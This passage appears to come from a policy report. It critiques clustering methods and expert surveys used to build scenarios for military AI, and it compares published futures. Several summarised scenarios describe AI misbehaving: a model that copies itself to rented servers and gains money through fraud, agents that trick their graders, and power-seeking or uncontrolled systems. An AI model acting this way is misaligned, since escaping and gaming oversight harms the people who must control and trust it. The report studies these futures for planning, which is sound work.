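The software then compares the four pairs. The four distances between the two voluntary pairs (1, 2, 2 and 1) average 1.5. Any other join would be at 2.5 or more, so the voluntary pairs merge at 1.5. The software could equally have begun by joining 2211 with 2221, which differ only in great-power relations, but the same group of four would have formed at the same height.

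That leaves three groups, which are binding rules, voluntary rules and no rules. The other linkages lead to the same three:

| Linkage | Height by which the three groups have formed | Binding to voluntary | Voluntary to none | Binding to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Complete | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under average linkage, no groups merge between heights 1.5 and 3.0. This is the longest gap in the tree and the natural place to cut it. Since the groups do not depend on the linkage method, the ministry has reasonable support for using three worlds.

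The distances do not support a division into two groups in the same way. The eight distances between the binding and voluntary groups add up to 24, as do the eight between the voluntary and no-rules groups, so both averages are 3.0. The software may break this tie by the order of the rows in the spreadsheet. Depending on that order, the ministry gets either a world with some rules and a world with none, or a world with a treaty and a world without one. Officials could easily find reasons for either division after seeing it, which makes the tie easy to miss. Complete linkage could even join the binding and no-rules groups and leave the voluntary group on its own, because the largest distance between each pair of groups is 4.

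Ties like this are common when distances can take only a few values. Fernández and Gómez (2023), in *mdendro*, examined genetic data on 51 grapevine varieties. The 1,275 distances between them had only 11 different values, and average linkage could produce 11,160 differently structured trees, depending on how the software broke the ties. Several widely used programs break ties without warning the user. Scenario bundles are just as exposed, since with 20 factors the mismatch distance between two different bundles can only be a whole number from 1 to 20. *MultiDendrograms* (2012) adds that complete linkage is especially prone to ties because it never creates a distance that was not in the original table. (Single linkage has the same property, but its tree comes out the same however the ties fall.)

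Fernández and Gómez propose joining all the tied groups at once and recording the range of distances among them. The ministry's tree would then go straight from three groups to one, with a range of 3.0 to 3.5. A team without their software can shuffle the order of its bundles, run the analysis again and see whether the groups change.

### Restraint without rules

If the ministry's experts now accept that an officer might approve each strike even where there are no rules, but keep their other exclusions, bundles 1321 and 1322 return. In both, great powers form hostile blocs and no international rules exist, but an officer still approves each strike.

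The new bundles join each other at height 1. Their average distance is 1.5 from the old no-rules pair, 2.5 from the binding pair and 3.0 from the voluntary group. They therefore join the old no-rules pair at 1.5, and the ministry still has three groups. Each group is now 3.0 from the other two.

The four bundles in the enlarged group share the same projections for rules and great-power relations, but two have full human control over strikes and two have none. An official who describes the group by its most common projections therefore cannot give a single projection for human control, which the ministry set up the exercise largely to study. The mismatch distance gives a difference in human control no more weight than a change of supplier.

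One response is to give human control more weight. *rCOSA* (2016) describes a distance that divides each mismatch by its own scale factor, so a scale factor of one half doubles a factor's weight. If the ministry doubles the weight of human control, the two kinds of no-rules bundle join at 2.5 instead of 1.5, and a cut anywhere between those heights gives four groups. However, 2.5 is also the distance from the restraint pair to the binding pair. With any weight above 2, the restraint pair would join the binding pair first, which would group a future of hostile blocs without rules with one of great-power dialogue under a treaty.

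The team therefore needs to justify its weights in writing before it sees the groups, because otherwise it can adjust the weights until the groups match the futures it expected. UNIDIR avoided this problem by giving all projections equal weight, though overlapping factors still count more than once.

The simpler response is to keep the distances unchanged and split the group by hand. The ministry keeps three worlds but writes two versions of the no-rules world, one with national restraint and one without. Anyone who disagrees can see exactly where the analysts changed the grouping, which is harder to see when the change is a weight in the distance formula.

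### Choosing the number of groups first

The best-known alternative, k-means, divides the items into a number of groups, k, that the analyst chooses, without building a tree. The software places k starting centres. It then assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. K-means is fast because it compares items only with the centres, whereas hierarchical clustering of 10,000 bundles needs about 50 million distances between pairs.

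K-means has the same problem with bundles as Ward linkage, because both rely on means. K-modes, a version of k-means for categorical data that Joshua Huang introduced in 1997, uses the most frequent projection of each factor as the centre and measures distance by counting mismatches. Dinh and colleagues note that both k-means and k-modes can stop at a suboptimal solution, depending on where they start.

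With the ministry's eight bundles, K-modes can stop at a division that is not the best available. If it is set to find two groups and starts from two voluntary bundles that differ only in the main developer, it can end with one group of state-developed futures and one of commercial futures. It stops there because every bundle is at least as close to its own group's centre as to the other. This division has 12 mismatches between bundles and centres, while either of the tied divisions by rules would have only 10. Running the software from many starting points makes such a result less likely. But if the ministry asked for two groups, k-means and K-modes would still return two, and neither would produce the tree whose gap suggests three.

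A team can also select individual bundles without grouping them. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, did so for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization. Their software first keeps the most consistent bundles, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000. It then finds the smallest set that includes every projection at least once, choosing bundles so that the least consistent one is as consistent as possible. Clustering can leave a projection out of the results, and this method prevents that. Grand-Clément acknowledges that some projections might appear in none of UNIDIR's worlds.

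Three bundles would be enough for the ministry, such as 1111, 2212 and 3321. National restraint, the future that clustering hides, would not have to appear even if the experts allowed it, because 1111 already includes an officer's approval and 3321 already includes the absence of rules. The method ensures that planners see every outcome, but not every important combination of outcomes.

### Checking the groups

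Clustering software finds groups in anything, including random numbers. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, made this point about methods that divide items into a fixed number of groups, and proposed a check that compares how close each item is to its own group and to the next nearest one. For each item, a is the average distance to the other members of its group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette width is:

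s = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

A silhouette width near 1 means the item clearly belongs in its group, one near 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative one suggests it is in the wrong group. Rousseeuw tested the measure on twelve countries, using Belgian political science students' ratings of how much each pair differed. The average width was 0.28 with two groups and 0.33 with three. In the two-group version, India was grouped with four communist states and had a width of −0.04, so it would have fit about as well in the other group.

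In the ministry's example, the bundle 2211 has an average distance of 1.33 from the rest of the voluntary group and 2.5 from the binding group, which gives it a width of 0.47. The binding and no-rules bundles each have a width of 0.67. The average over all eight bundles is 0.57. Either division into two groups lowers that average to 0.39, and splitting the voluntary group to make four lowers it to 0.47, so this check also supports three groups.

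Groups with a good silhouette may not be useful for the decision. With the two restraint bundles added, three groups have an average silhouette width of 0.52. Splitting the no-rules group by human control lowers it to 0.44, but the ministry needs that split. Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, also warn that silhouettes work best for compact, well-separated groups and can mislead for other shapes.

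The cophenetic correlation checks the whole tree instead of one set of groups. For each pair of items, the analyst takes the original distance d and the height h at which the two first share a group, and calculates the ordinary correlation between them:

r = Σ (d − mean d)(h − mean h) ÷ √[Σ (d − mean d)² × Σ (h − mean h)²]

A value near 1 means that the tree preserves the original distances well. The ministry's tree scores 0.81 with average linkage and 0.80 with either single or complete linkage. Average linkage also does well on this measure in *Versatile linkage* (2019), but a difference of 0.01 is too small to justify choosing it. The measure also doesn't help with the tie, because both versions of the tree score the same. *Reliable Agglomerative Clustering* (2019) raises the more general objection that two linkages can produce trees of identical shape with quite different scores because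 they calculate heights differently.

Resampling tests whether the groups stay similar when the data change. Wycik and colleagues' software repeatedly draws two random parts of the data, clusters each, and compares the results for the items that appear in both. It scores the agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes a check on individual groups. For each original group, it finds the most similar group in the resampled data and divides the number of members they share by the number that belong to either. This check will reveal a single weak group even if the overall score is good.

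These tests suit surveys, where different respondents might have answered. The ministry's eight bundles are all the combinations that the experts allowed, not a sample, so resampling can show only how much the groups depend on particular bundles. If the ministry deletes any one bundle, average linkage still finds the same three groups among the other seven. But deleting one bundle can change which groups merge when the three are reduced to two. Without 2211, the voluntary group is closer to the no-rules group (2.83) than to the binding group (3.17). Without 2221, it is closer to the binding group.

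Wycik and colleagues regard stability as necessary but not sufficient, because very simple groupings are often stable and uninformative. Groups can also be stable when the judgements behind them are wrong. For scenario work, removing one expert or one factor at a time is a more revealing test.

Removing an expert means recalculating the consistency ratings, rebuilding the list of bundles and clustering again. Suppose one expert's vote decided that binding rules cannot coexist with hostile blocs. Without that vote, bundles 1121 and 1122 return to the list and join the binding group at 1.5. The ministry still has three groups, but its treaty world now includes futures in which the great powers are hostile, so officials would have to plan for a treaty among rivals.

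Removing a factor has a larger effect. The three groups remain if the ministry drops either great-power relations or the main developer, but not if it drops either human control or rules. Without human control, moving from binding to voluntary rules changes one factor, as does moving from dialogue to hostile blocs. Single linkage then joins all eight bundles at height 1, and average linkage no longer has a clear place to stop at three groups. The same happens if the ministry keeps all four factors but places voluntary rules and the officer's veto halfway between their neighbours.

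The three groups therefore depend on counting rules and human control twice, since the two always change together in the original eight bundles. The ministry can still defend its three worlds because it is asking about rules and control and may want them to dominate the grouping. It should present the worlds as a result of that emphasis, not as three kinds of future discovered with the software.

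### Probability, cause and order in time

A group's share of the bundles does not measure its probability. Half of the ministry's bundles are in the voluntary group because the experts ruled out binding rules with hostile blocs and no rules with dialogue, but allowed voluntary rules with either. If the ministry split voluntary rules into two projections, say a political declaration and a code of conduct, the group would grow from four bundles to eight without any change in the outlook for diplomacy. A team that needs probabilities has to ask for them separately.

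Clustering also does not identify causes. In the ministry's binding group, a treaty always comes with an officer's approval of each strike. That link comes from the experts' decisions about which pairs to allow, so it is not evidence that treaties produce human control. The mismatch distance is the same in both directions, so it could not distinguish a treaty that changes practice from one that armies accept because they already follow it.

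The tree can also mislead people about time, because it looks like a branching history. Its heights measure differences between bundles, not years, so the join at 1.5 is not an event. Each bundle describes only the situation in 2035. The code 3321 would apply whether the CCW talks failed in 2028 or states agreed a treaty and abandoned it in 2033, although a ministry would prepare for those two histories very differently.

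Some defence researchers avoid this limit by clustering whole paths. *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* (Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser, 2024) groups the time series that a simulation produces, so two futures that end in the same state can fall into different groups. This requires a simulation model of how the factors change, which a table of consistency ratings does not provide.

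## Two expert surveys whose answers were clustered

Clustering can also group experts' survey answers instead of combinations of outcomes. Two 2022 studies did this, one for military technologies and one for advanced AI in general. Both used k-means, so each team had to choose the number of groups.

### Thirty experts on twelve technologies

Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, surveyed 30 experts for a peace research institute in Hamburg. They asked about the military uses of twelve technologies up to 2040. Four were uses of AI in command and intelligence, in weapons, in cyber operations and in information warfare. The others were two uses of quantum technology, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed energy weapons such as lasers, physical and cognitive human enhancement, and synthetic biology.

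There were 54 questions on each technology. Six asked only for written comments, which leaves 48 numerical scores. Nine of these rated the technology's maturity in the United States, Russia and China in 2021, 2030 and 2040, on a nine-point scale. The other 39 rated its effects from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent") in three areas:

- Arms race stability, meaning that states have no incentive to build more or better nuclear weapons (11 questions).
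- Crisis stability, meaning that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis (10 questions).
- Humanitarian principles, meaning the moral and legal limits on conduct in war, such as sparing civilians (18 questions).

Most of the questions came in pairs, one about good effects and one about bad, because the same technology can have both.

The team looked for experts who could judge at least five of the technologies, and few seem to have scored many more than that. The survey produced about 8,000 scores, enough for roughly 167 sets of 48, which works out to about 14 experts per technology rather than 30.

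All 30 experts were based in Western Europe or North America, and the team found them through its own professional networks. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that, probably as a result, many of the effects the experts considered stabilising would strengthen the United States and its allies against their rivals. Chinese or Russian experts might well have scored the same effects as destabilising.

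### Five groups

The team tried different numbers of clusters and settled on five. The table gives the harm that the experts expected from each group.

| Group | Technologies | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic and non-kinetic warfare | AI for information warfare, anti-satellite, directed energy and hypersonic weapons | Medium to high | High | Medium |
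| Militarised AI | AI for cyber operations, for weapons, and for command and intelligence | Low to high | Medium | Low to medium |
| Human enhancement | Physical and cognitive enhancement | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Militarised quantum | Both quantum uses | Low to medium | Low | Low |
| Weaponised biotechnology | Synthetic biology | Medium | Low to medium | High |

The team used two measures in choosing five groups. The average silhouette width was below 0.5, which suggests the groups were moderately separated at best. The Calinski-Harabasz score, which compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them, was just over 12. That score has no accepted threshold, but the team judged from a graph of it that five groups were a reasonable fit.

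With 48 scores for only twelve technologies, the distances between technologies could all become nearly equal, which would make any grouping arbitrary. Favaro and colleagues plotted the distances to check for this, found two peaks instead of one, and took this as a sign that the groups were meaningful. The two peaks are fairly weak evidence for five groups in particular. A single unusual technology would be far from the other eleven, and those 11 distances, out of 66 in total, could be enough to produce the second peak. Synthetic biology, which has a group to itself, may be such a case.

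The groups are also based less purely on impact than the report suggests. Nine of the 48 scores measure maturity, on a nine-point scale that allows larger differences than the six-point scale for effects. Unless the team rescaled the answers, which it does not mention doing, two technologies could fall into different groups partly because one is closer to deployment.

### What the experts expected from AI

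For each area, the team compared a technology's average score for good effects with its average score for bad ones. The results for AI were:

| Use of AI | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and intelligence | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Cyber operations | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
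| Information warfare | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

AI for command and intelligence and its quantum equivalent were the only two technologies that the experts expected to do more good than harm in two areas. The experts' main reason was that leaders who can see clearly what is happening are less likely to escalate by accident. But they worried that officers would accept the software's output uncritically, and that faster decisions would increase the pressure to strike first. The good and bad scores were closer for this use of AI than for any other technology in the survey, so "strengthens" describes a small difference.

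The experts expected AI in weapons to raise American spending, partly because of a belief, which may be wrong, that such weapons will outperform people. They thought drone swarms and long-range munitions could contribute to a first strike that destroys an enemy's nuclear forces. Their humanitarian concerns included flawed targeting data, the loss of human control and a lower political threshold for going to war, though some thought better information could protect civilians. The category covers both autonomous weapons and software that helps officers choose targets, so its scores do not reflect views on autonomous weapons alone.

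In cyber operations, the experts feared more destructive covert attacks, interference with command systems and accidental harm to hospitals and power grids. They rated AI for information warfare among the worst of the twelve technologies for crisis stability. They doubted that a faked video could trigger a nuclear launch by itself, because several checks would have to fail first. They worried more that a long disinformation campaign would divide a leader's advisers over what to believe.

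### Can one rule cover unlike technologies?

The four technologies in the first group have little in common technically, yet the experts expected similar harm from them. Favaro and colleagues therefore argue that regulating technologies one at a time may not work, and that controls may need to target effects that several technologies share.

The survey gives this less support than it first appears to. Before the survey, the team had sorted the twelve technologies into four technical categories: AI, quantum, biotechnology and human enhancement, and "projectiles, propulsions, and platforms". The clusters contain 11 pairs of technologies, and eight of them come from the same technical category. The other three each pair AI for information warfare with a weapon in its cluster. If that one technology had joined the other AI uses, each cluster would have fallen within a single category. However,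 the category for projectiles and platforms is very broad, and the experts gave similar scores to machines as different as a laser and a hypersonic missile.

Technologies with similar scores can also create risk through different mechanisms. Anti-satellite weapons can blind an enemy's early warning system, hypersonic missiles can destroy command posts deep inside a country, and lasers can damage sensors. A pledge not to attack nuclear command systems would address all three dangers. It would do little about information warfare, because the experts expected it to affect people near the chain of command rather than the systems themselves. One rule could cover three of the four technologies, which partly supports the argument, but the clustering alone would not have shown that information warfare was the exception.

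The militarised AI group is a harder case because it combines AI for command and intelligence, which the experts expected to improve stability in a crisis, with AI for weapons and cyber operations, which they expected to damage it. A government that regulated this group as a unit might restrict the use of AI that the experts considered most helpful.

Favaro and colleagues cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose negotiators linked limits on defensive missiles to limits on offensive ones. Those technologies belonged together because each affected the value of the other. K-means groups technologies that have similar scores, whether or not they interact. For example, anti-satellite weapons threaten the satellites that supply AI intelligence systems with data, but the two are in different groups. The treaty is a good argument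 for regulating interacting technologies jointly, but finding them would require asking experts about pairs of technologies.

An earlier survey offers a rough check on whether the groups are stable. Favaro (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, collected 61 responses on ten technologies and used k-means to form four groups. Directed energy weapons formed their own group, but in the Hamburg study they were grouped with anti-satellite and hypersonic weapons. AI for intelligence was grouped with small satellites in the earlier study and with other uses of AI in the later one. Favaro asked different questions, about a crisis involving Britain and about obstacles to British adoption, so the results do not contradict each other. They suggest that how a technology is grouped depends heavily on the questions and on which other technologies are on the list. The earlier study also gives the general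 idea some support, because its most worrying group included both satellite spoofing and deepfakes.

### A survey from before the war

The experts returned their answers in November 2021, three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They already expected Russia to face greater obstacles than the other two countries, and Favaro and colleagues note that sanctions could add to those obstacles. The experts had not yet seen how both sides would use drones and AI in the war.

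Two of the survey's questions asked how each technology would affect existing arms control agreements between the United States and Russia. New START, the last treaty that required the two countries to be transparent about their strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*. Anyone who repeated the survey now would have to rewrite those questions.

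The experts expected all twelve technologies to be deployable in all three countries by 2040, and about half by 2030. Favaro and colleagues suspect that their choice of end date influenced the 2040 result. The experts also agreed more about the future than about the present, which is odd for a forecast. Much of this agreement probably comes from the nine-point scale, because answers bunch together at the top when experts expect a technology to reach it. The experts agreed completely about AI in cyber operations for both 2030 and 2040.

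### Four futures for advanced AI

The second study, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), covers AI in general, with military use as one part. It divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, equivalent to factors, such as the speed of progress, relations between competing developers, and international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible outcomes, or "conditions". Those for relations between developers include cooperation, isolation, monopoly by large companies, and an arms race in which governments militarise AI.

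Respondents scored each condition for its likelihood and for its impact on society and security. The team approached AI companies, universities, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums about AI risk. It received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found hard to judge. Respondents ranged from beginners to people working in AI safety, and the beginners' scores varied much more.

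An arms race scored 0.67 for likelihood and 0.86 for impact, where a higher impact score means greater disruption or harm. Only a very fast leap in AI capabilities scored higher for impact, at 0.88. The team paired conditions and averaged their scores, used k-means to sort 1,120 pairs into four groups, and wrote a future scenario for each group.

| Future | How advanced AI develops | Expected arrival | Main danger |
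|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, as countries turn inward and scattered innovators look for new methods | After about 2062 | Cyberattacks and other misuse |
| Accelerating Change | Quickly, under a few powerful companies in competing countries | About 2042 to 2062 | Institutions cannot keep up |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Through networks of many simpler systems that interact and adapt | About 2042 to 2062 | Systems pursue the wrong goals and run out of control |
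| Emergence | In a sudden leap, in a non-Western state during an arms race | Before about 2042 | Systems seek power |

In Emergence, the most directly military of the four futures, governments treat AI as a strategic asset, and large AI companies either work with the armed forces or come under state ownership. In Balancing Act, countries struggle to balance cyber attack and defence during sporadic conflicts. None of the 14 dimensions concerns human control over weapons or a treaty on autonomous weapons, so a defence ministry could use these futures only as background to its own scenarios.

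Kilian and colleagues give the number of conditions as 47, but their results table and appendix of definitions both list 46. Their total of 15,116,544 combinations (4⁴ × 3¹⁰) is also based on 46 conditions, four for each of four dimensions and three for each of the other ten.

A more serious puzzle is that the study clusters 1,120 pairs, although 46 conditions form only 1,035 and 47 would form only 1,081. Of the 1,035, only 981 join conditions from different dimensions. The rest join alternatives, such as cooperation and an arms race. The 1,120 pairs are also what remained after a check that was supposed to remove redundant and inconsistent ones. Some pairs may appear twice, but readers cannot tell which pairs the check removed, if any.

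### Why averages cannot show what fits together

UNIDIR's experts rated pairs of outcomes for consistency. Kilian and colleagues instead asked their respondents to judge each condition independently, then calculated a score for each pair by averaging. Their respondents never said whether two conditions could occur together, and that judgement can't be calculated from their answers.

An arms race and strong international governance, for example, are hard to combine, because strong governance includes international agreements and inspections. This pair averages 0.505 for impact and 0.55 for likelihood. Weak governance combined with an "ecology" of many interacting AI systems is much easier to imagine, and this pair averages 0.525 and 0.55. K-means would place the two pairs close together, although they share no conditions and only the second forms an obvious scenario.

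Averaging the two scores is also the wrong way to estimate how likely the pair is. If the likelihood scores were probabilities, an arms race would have a 67 per cent chance and strong governance a 43 per cent chance. The chance of both would then be between 10 and 43 per cent, so the average of 55 per cent would be too high.

Because the clustering used these averages, it mainly sorted pairs by how high they scored. Kilian and colleagues describe the four groups as running from the lowest scores to the highest. A sudden leap in capabilities, an arms race, power-seeking systems and arrival within 20 years all had very high impact scores, and all four are in the Emergence group. The method would have grouped them even if they were unrelated, though they may well belong together, since an arms race could speed up AI development.

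The study's more promising analysis calculates correlations between conditions and finds two communities, one with slow or widely distributed progress and stronger governance, and the other with fast, centralised progress, weak governance and an arms race. But these correlations show only that the conditions' scores rise and fall together, and the study takes its futures from the k-means groups instead.

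### The timeline scores

Kilian and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do most cognitive tasks that people do. "20 to 40 years" scored 0.66, "over 40 years" 0.43 and "under 20 years" 0.42. The study reports these scores as percentages, but they add up to 151 per cent.

Some excess would be possible because the periods overlap. The definitions put the first before 2040 and the second between 2035 and 2070, while "over 40 years" from the survey date begins in about 2062. But for the scores to be probabilities, at least 51 per cent of the total would have to fall within the overlaps, which cover only about 13 years. Respondents much more likely used the scale to rank the options. *AI Alternative Futures*, an online call for respondents that describes the same 14-dimension model, asks people to rank the options in each dimension from most to least plausible. In a reply below the call,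 the graduate student who ran the survey calls it "rather ambiguous".

The scores therefore support only the conclusion that respondents in 2022 found 20 to 40 years the most plausible of the three. They don't show that two-thirds of experts expected it, or that it had a two-thirds chance. Dividing each score by 1.51 would make them add up to 100 per cent (44, 28 and 28), but readers could then mistake the ranking for a forecast.

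That ranking dates from 2022. Kilian and colleagues already saw then that people were coming to expect advanced AI sooner, and they quote the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. Many forecasters have since moved their dates closer, and by late 2026 some expected it within a few years. Only Emergence has advanced AI arriving before about 2042, and the study rates it the least likely of the four futures. A ministry planning for 2035 that used the 2022 scores to decide which futures to drop would probably drop Emergence, the one it most needs to examine.

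Kilian and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that experts have a poor record of predicting AI, that some dimensions depend on others, and that not all of the dimensions are mutually exclusive, which some respondents objected to. They present the futures as a way to explore possibilities, not as predictions. That use is reasonable and doesn't require the likelihood scores, since the stories themselves raise questions that a ministry might otherwise miss.

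### Clustering and backcasting together

Favaro and colleagues go straight from their groups to general advice on arms control, while Kilian and colleagues stop after describing their futures. Neither team used hierarchical clustering or worked backwards from its results. Hierarchical clustering and backcasting have so far been used separately in this kind of work, but a team could try them together with the Hamburg data.

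The annex to the Hamburg study gives each technology's average score on every impact question. A tree built from these averages alone would show whether AI for information warfare joins the three weapons early or late, without the influence of maturity. The maturity forecasts could then supply dates for a backcast. The experts expected hypersonic and directed energy weapons to mature rapidly by 2030, so a team that wanted limits in place before widespread deployment would have to work back from that year and would have very little time.

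## The worlds that published exercises describe

Backcasting starts from a described future, and six published exercises offer several to choose from. Their methods vary widely, from cluster analysis to one retired general's judgement. The exercises also begin with different uncertainties, such as how well states will get along or how capable AI will become.

### Worlds that start from politics

Clustering software grouped the projections behind UNIDIR's five worlds for 2045, and people then wrote a narrative around each group. Grand-Clément prints the narratives in full, and they make it fairly clear which of the four projections on governing and weaponising new technology each world contains.

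In War and Peace, two superpowers lead opposing blocs and fight frequent small proxy wars instead of confronting each other. States have failed to agree on new rules, and they weaponise any technology that might help them win. Yet innovation has stalled, partly because an economic crash in 2032 cut research funding. Armed forces could still exploit earlier inventions, but the narrative doesn't describe how good AI was when progress stopped.

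Paradise Lost has the same technology projection, with no new rules and more weaponisation, but here the superpowers fight each other directly. In Waiting for Godot, private companies have overtaken states as the leading actors in world affairs. States have agreed no new rules, but they have hardly weaponised technology any further. In the narrative, this is because they prefer cyberattacks, disinformation and economic pressure, which rarely lead to wars between states. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because these tactics also fuel civil conflicts, and the people fighting in them would have good reason to want cheap armed drones.

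Fragmented Fault Lines describes a world divided into several wary spheres of influence. States there agree on additional rules for new technology but still build advanced weapons, an attitude described in the narrative as "precautionary yet prepared". A Modern Utopia is the only scenario in which new rules prevent weaponisation. Its great powers cooperate and wars are rare. It also has a crash in 2032, but the crash helps persuade a new generation of leaders to work together. These opposite reactions to a crash come from the writers rather than from the clustering.

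*Navigating Uncertainty* (2025), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, reports the results of a much quicker exercise. In November 2024, RSIS asked workshop participants to imagine arms control for disruptive technologies, including AI, in 2034. The organisers supplied one future, "continued growth", as a reference. Participants then had 80 minutes to discuss and sketch others based on collapse, limits and transformation.

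In one of the resulting futures, arms control keeps pace with technology, but the growth of private chipmakers gives the United States less reason to defend Taiwan. Confidence in American security guarantees falls, though participants expected the arms control system to survive. In another, strategic stability breaks down and weapons spread unchecked until a major crisis forces fundamental change. The published account contains very little about AI itself. The organisers chose the patterns in advance, so the inclusion of a collapse is not evidence of how likely one is.

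### Worlds that start from AI capability

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used expert consultation and morphological analysis to develop the five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. A chart places the scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development, but only to show roughly how they differ. Besides the three described here, the scenarios cover geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI.

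In The Plateau, AI progress levels off by late 2026. Companies run out of high-quality data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades their work. Talk of an AI arms race fades because defence analysts no longer expect AI to provide a decisive military advantage. In Big AI, a few American companies with the best access to chips dominate, China falls behind, and agents are highly capable but still need human oversight.

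Diplomacy is the most useful of the three for military AI because it shows rivals reaching an agreement step by step. In it, a commercial model called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and collects about $140,000, mainly through online fraud. The sum is small, but public alarm leads to a summit in Washington, shared funding for safety research and plans for an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

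In early 2029 the American and Chinese presidents, who still distrust each other, agree to stop companies from publicly releasing more capable models and to ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Each side can verify the other's compliance. Neither gives up internal development, and each still worries about the other's secret military AI. The deal is possible partly because it leaves out the military uses that are hardest to verify.

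*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Canada's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. Each scenario combines one of five rates of AI progress, one of two levels of controllability and one of three patterns of competition among developers. From the 30 possible combinations, Cass-Beggs and da Mota selected five by judgement, favouring extreme ones that governments tend to neglect. The hosts sent participants the scenarios in a background paper before the workshop.

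AI Stall covers autonomous weapons in the most detail. In it, they are cheap and widespread by 2030, although AI is only slightly better than in 2026, and armed forces have to re-equip quickly. Cass-Beggs and da Mota first write that these weapons give lesser powers a chance to improve their position, then that the weapons still favour the richest states. The difference matters because a small state that expected to gain from such weapons would have less reason to support a treaty.

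In Precarious Precipice, AI matches or surpasses people in many mental skills by 2030, but bottlenecks keep it below human level in a few others. A sudden advance, such as the ability to find an enemy's mobile nuclear missiles, could undermine deterrence. The remaining scenarios involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most or all mental tasks. In Hypercompetition, two or more rivals each control a superintelligence. In Hyperpower, a single government or company controls the only one, and in Rogue ASI, nobody controls the superintelligence.

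Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that people could control a superintelligence, but include the possibility because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They present international rules, such as limits on AI in key military decisions, mainly as recommendations, so readers don't see how a rivalry would develop with those rules in force.

### Worlds written for military planners

*Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* describes three futures for American command and control (C2) in 2035. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who worked on Project Maven, wrote them alone in 2024.

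In Revolution, American forces use AI at every level, and China is deterred from invading Taiwan. Autonomous weapons act within limits that people set, after a review by senior officials. In Regression, the Pentagon rushes untested software into service, and its personnel trust the software too much. The United States loses a battle in the South China Sea, and China prepares to invade Taiwan. In Evolution, which Shanahan considers the most likely, American forces win the same battle after a decade of experiments and budget reform.

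International opposition to autonomous weapons appears only in Regression, as an information campaign by Russia and China. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's reviews stall and China fields autonomous weapons first. The campaign is somewhat inconsistent with Russia's votes against UN resolutions on these weapons, though a state can oppose a treaty and still campaign against a rival's weapons.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) summarises what five worlds from an earlier ministry publication, *Global Strategic Trends*, have in common, and adds no worlds of its own. "Good bets" are features of all five, "probable bets" appear in many, and a final list covers developments that are unlikely but would have large effects. The good bets include growing rivalry among major powers, more autonomous weapons and AI at the core of military decisions.

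The ministry describes a gradual reduction in human control. People who now approve an action ("in the loop") would first move to supervising it ("on the loop"). If AI verifiably outperforms humans, they might then only start the process or, in some circumstances, have no part in it.

The list of unlikely developments includes megacities becoming military powers. It also includes actors respecting established international law and introducing norms for new technology. That entry combines two developments that would both have to happen, so its place on the list doesn't necessarily mean that new norms alone are unlikely. States have already agreed on some voluntary norms for military AI, though not all of those states respect existing law.

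### The worlds side by side

The table compares the worlds described above. "Not stated" under human control means that the description does not cover control over weapons.

| Exercise and target year | World | AI or innovation | Great powers | Rules | Human control | Who controls development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-Clément, 2045 | War and Peace | Innovation stalled | Two blocs, proxy wars | None new | Not stated | States dominate |
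| | Waiting for Godot | Concentrated in a few states | Tense, little open war | None new | Not stated | Private companies |
| | Paradise Lost | Concentrated, benefits elites | Direct wars | None new | Not stated | A few states |
| | Fragmented Fault Lines | Uneven | Several wary spheres | New, but weapons follow anyway | Not stated | States, under company influence |
| | A Modern Utopia | Widely shared | Cooperative | New and effective | Not stated | States and companies |
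| RSIS, 2034 | Arms control keeps pace | Not stated | US guarantees weaken | Existing system survives | Not stated | Chipmakers gain influence |
| | Arms control fails | Not stated | Fragmented, proxy wars | Break down | Not stated | Companies may evade rules |
| Özcan and colleagues, 2029 to 2032 | The Plateau | Levels off by late 2026 | Tense, arms race fades | Mostly voluntary at first | Not stated | Many developers |
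| | Big AI | Capable agents | US ahead of China | Limits on open models | People oversee agents | A few US companies |
| | Diplomacy | AI speeds up its own progress | Distrustful, but make a deal | Limits on public release | One model escapes | US and Chinese companies |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2030 | AI Stall | Slightly above 2026 | Balance barely changes | Recommended only | Autonomous weapons widespread | Many companies |
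| | Precarious Precipice | Human level or better in many skills, not all | Possible arms race | Recommended only | People risk losing influence | Many companies and states |
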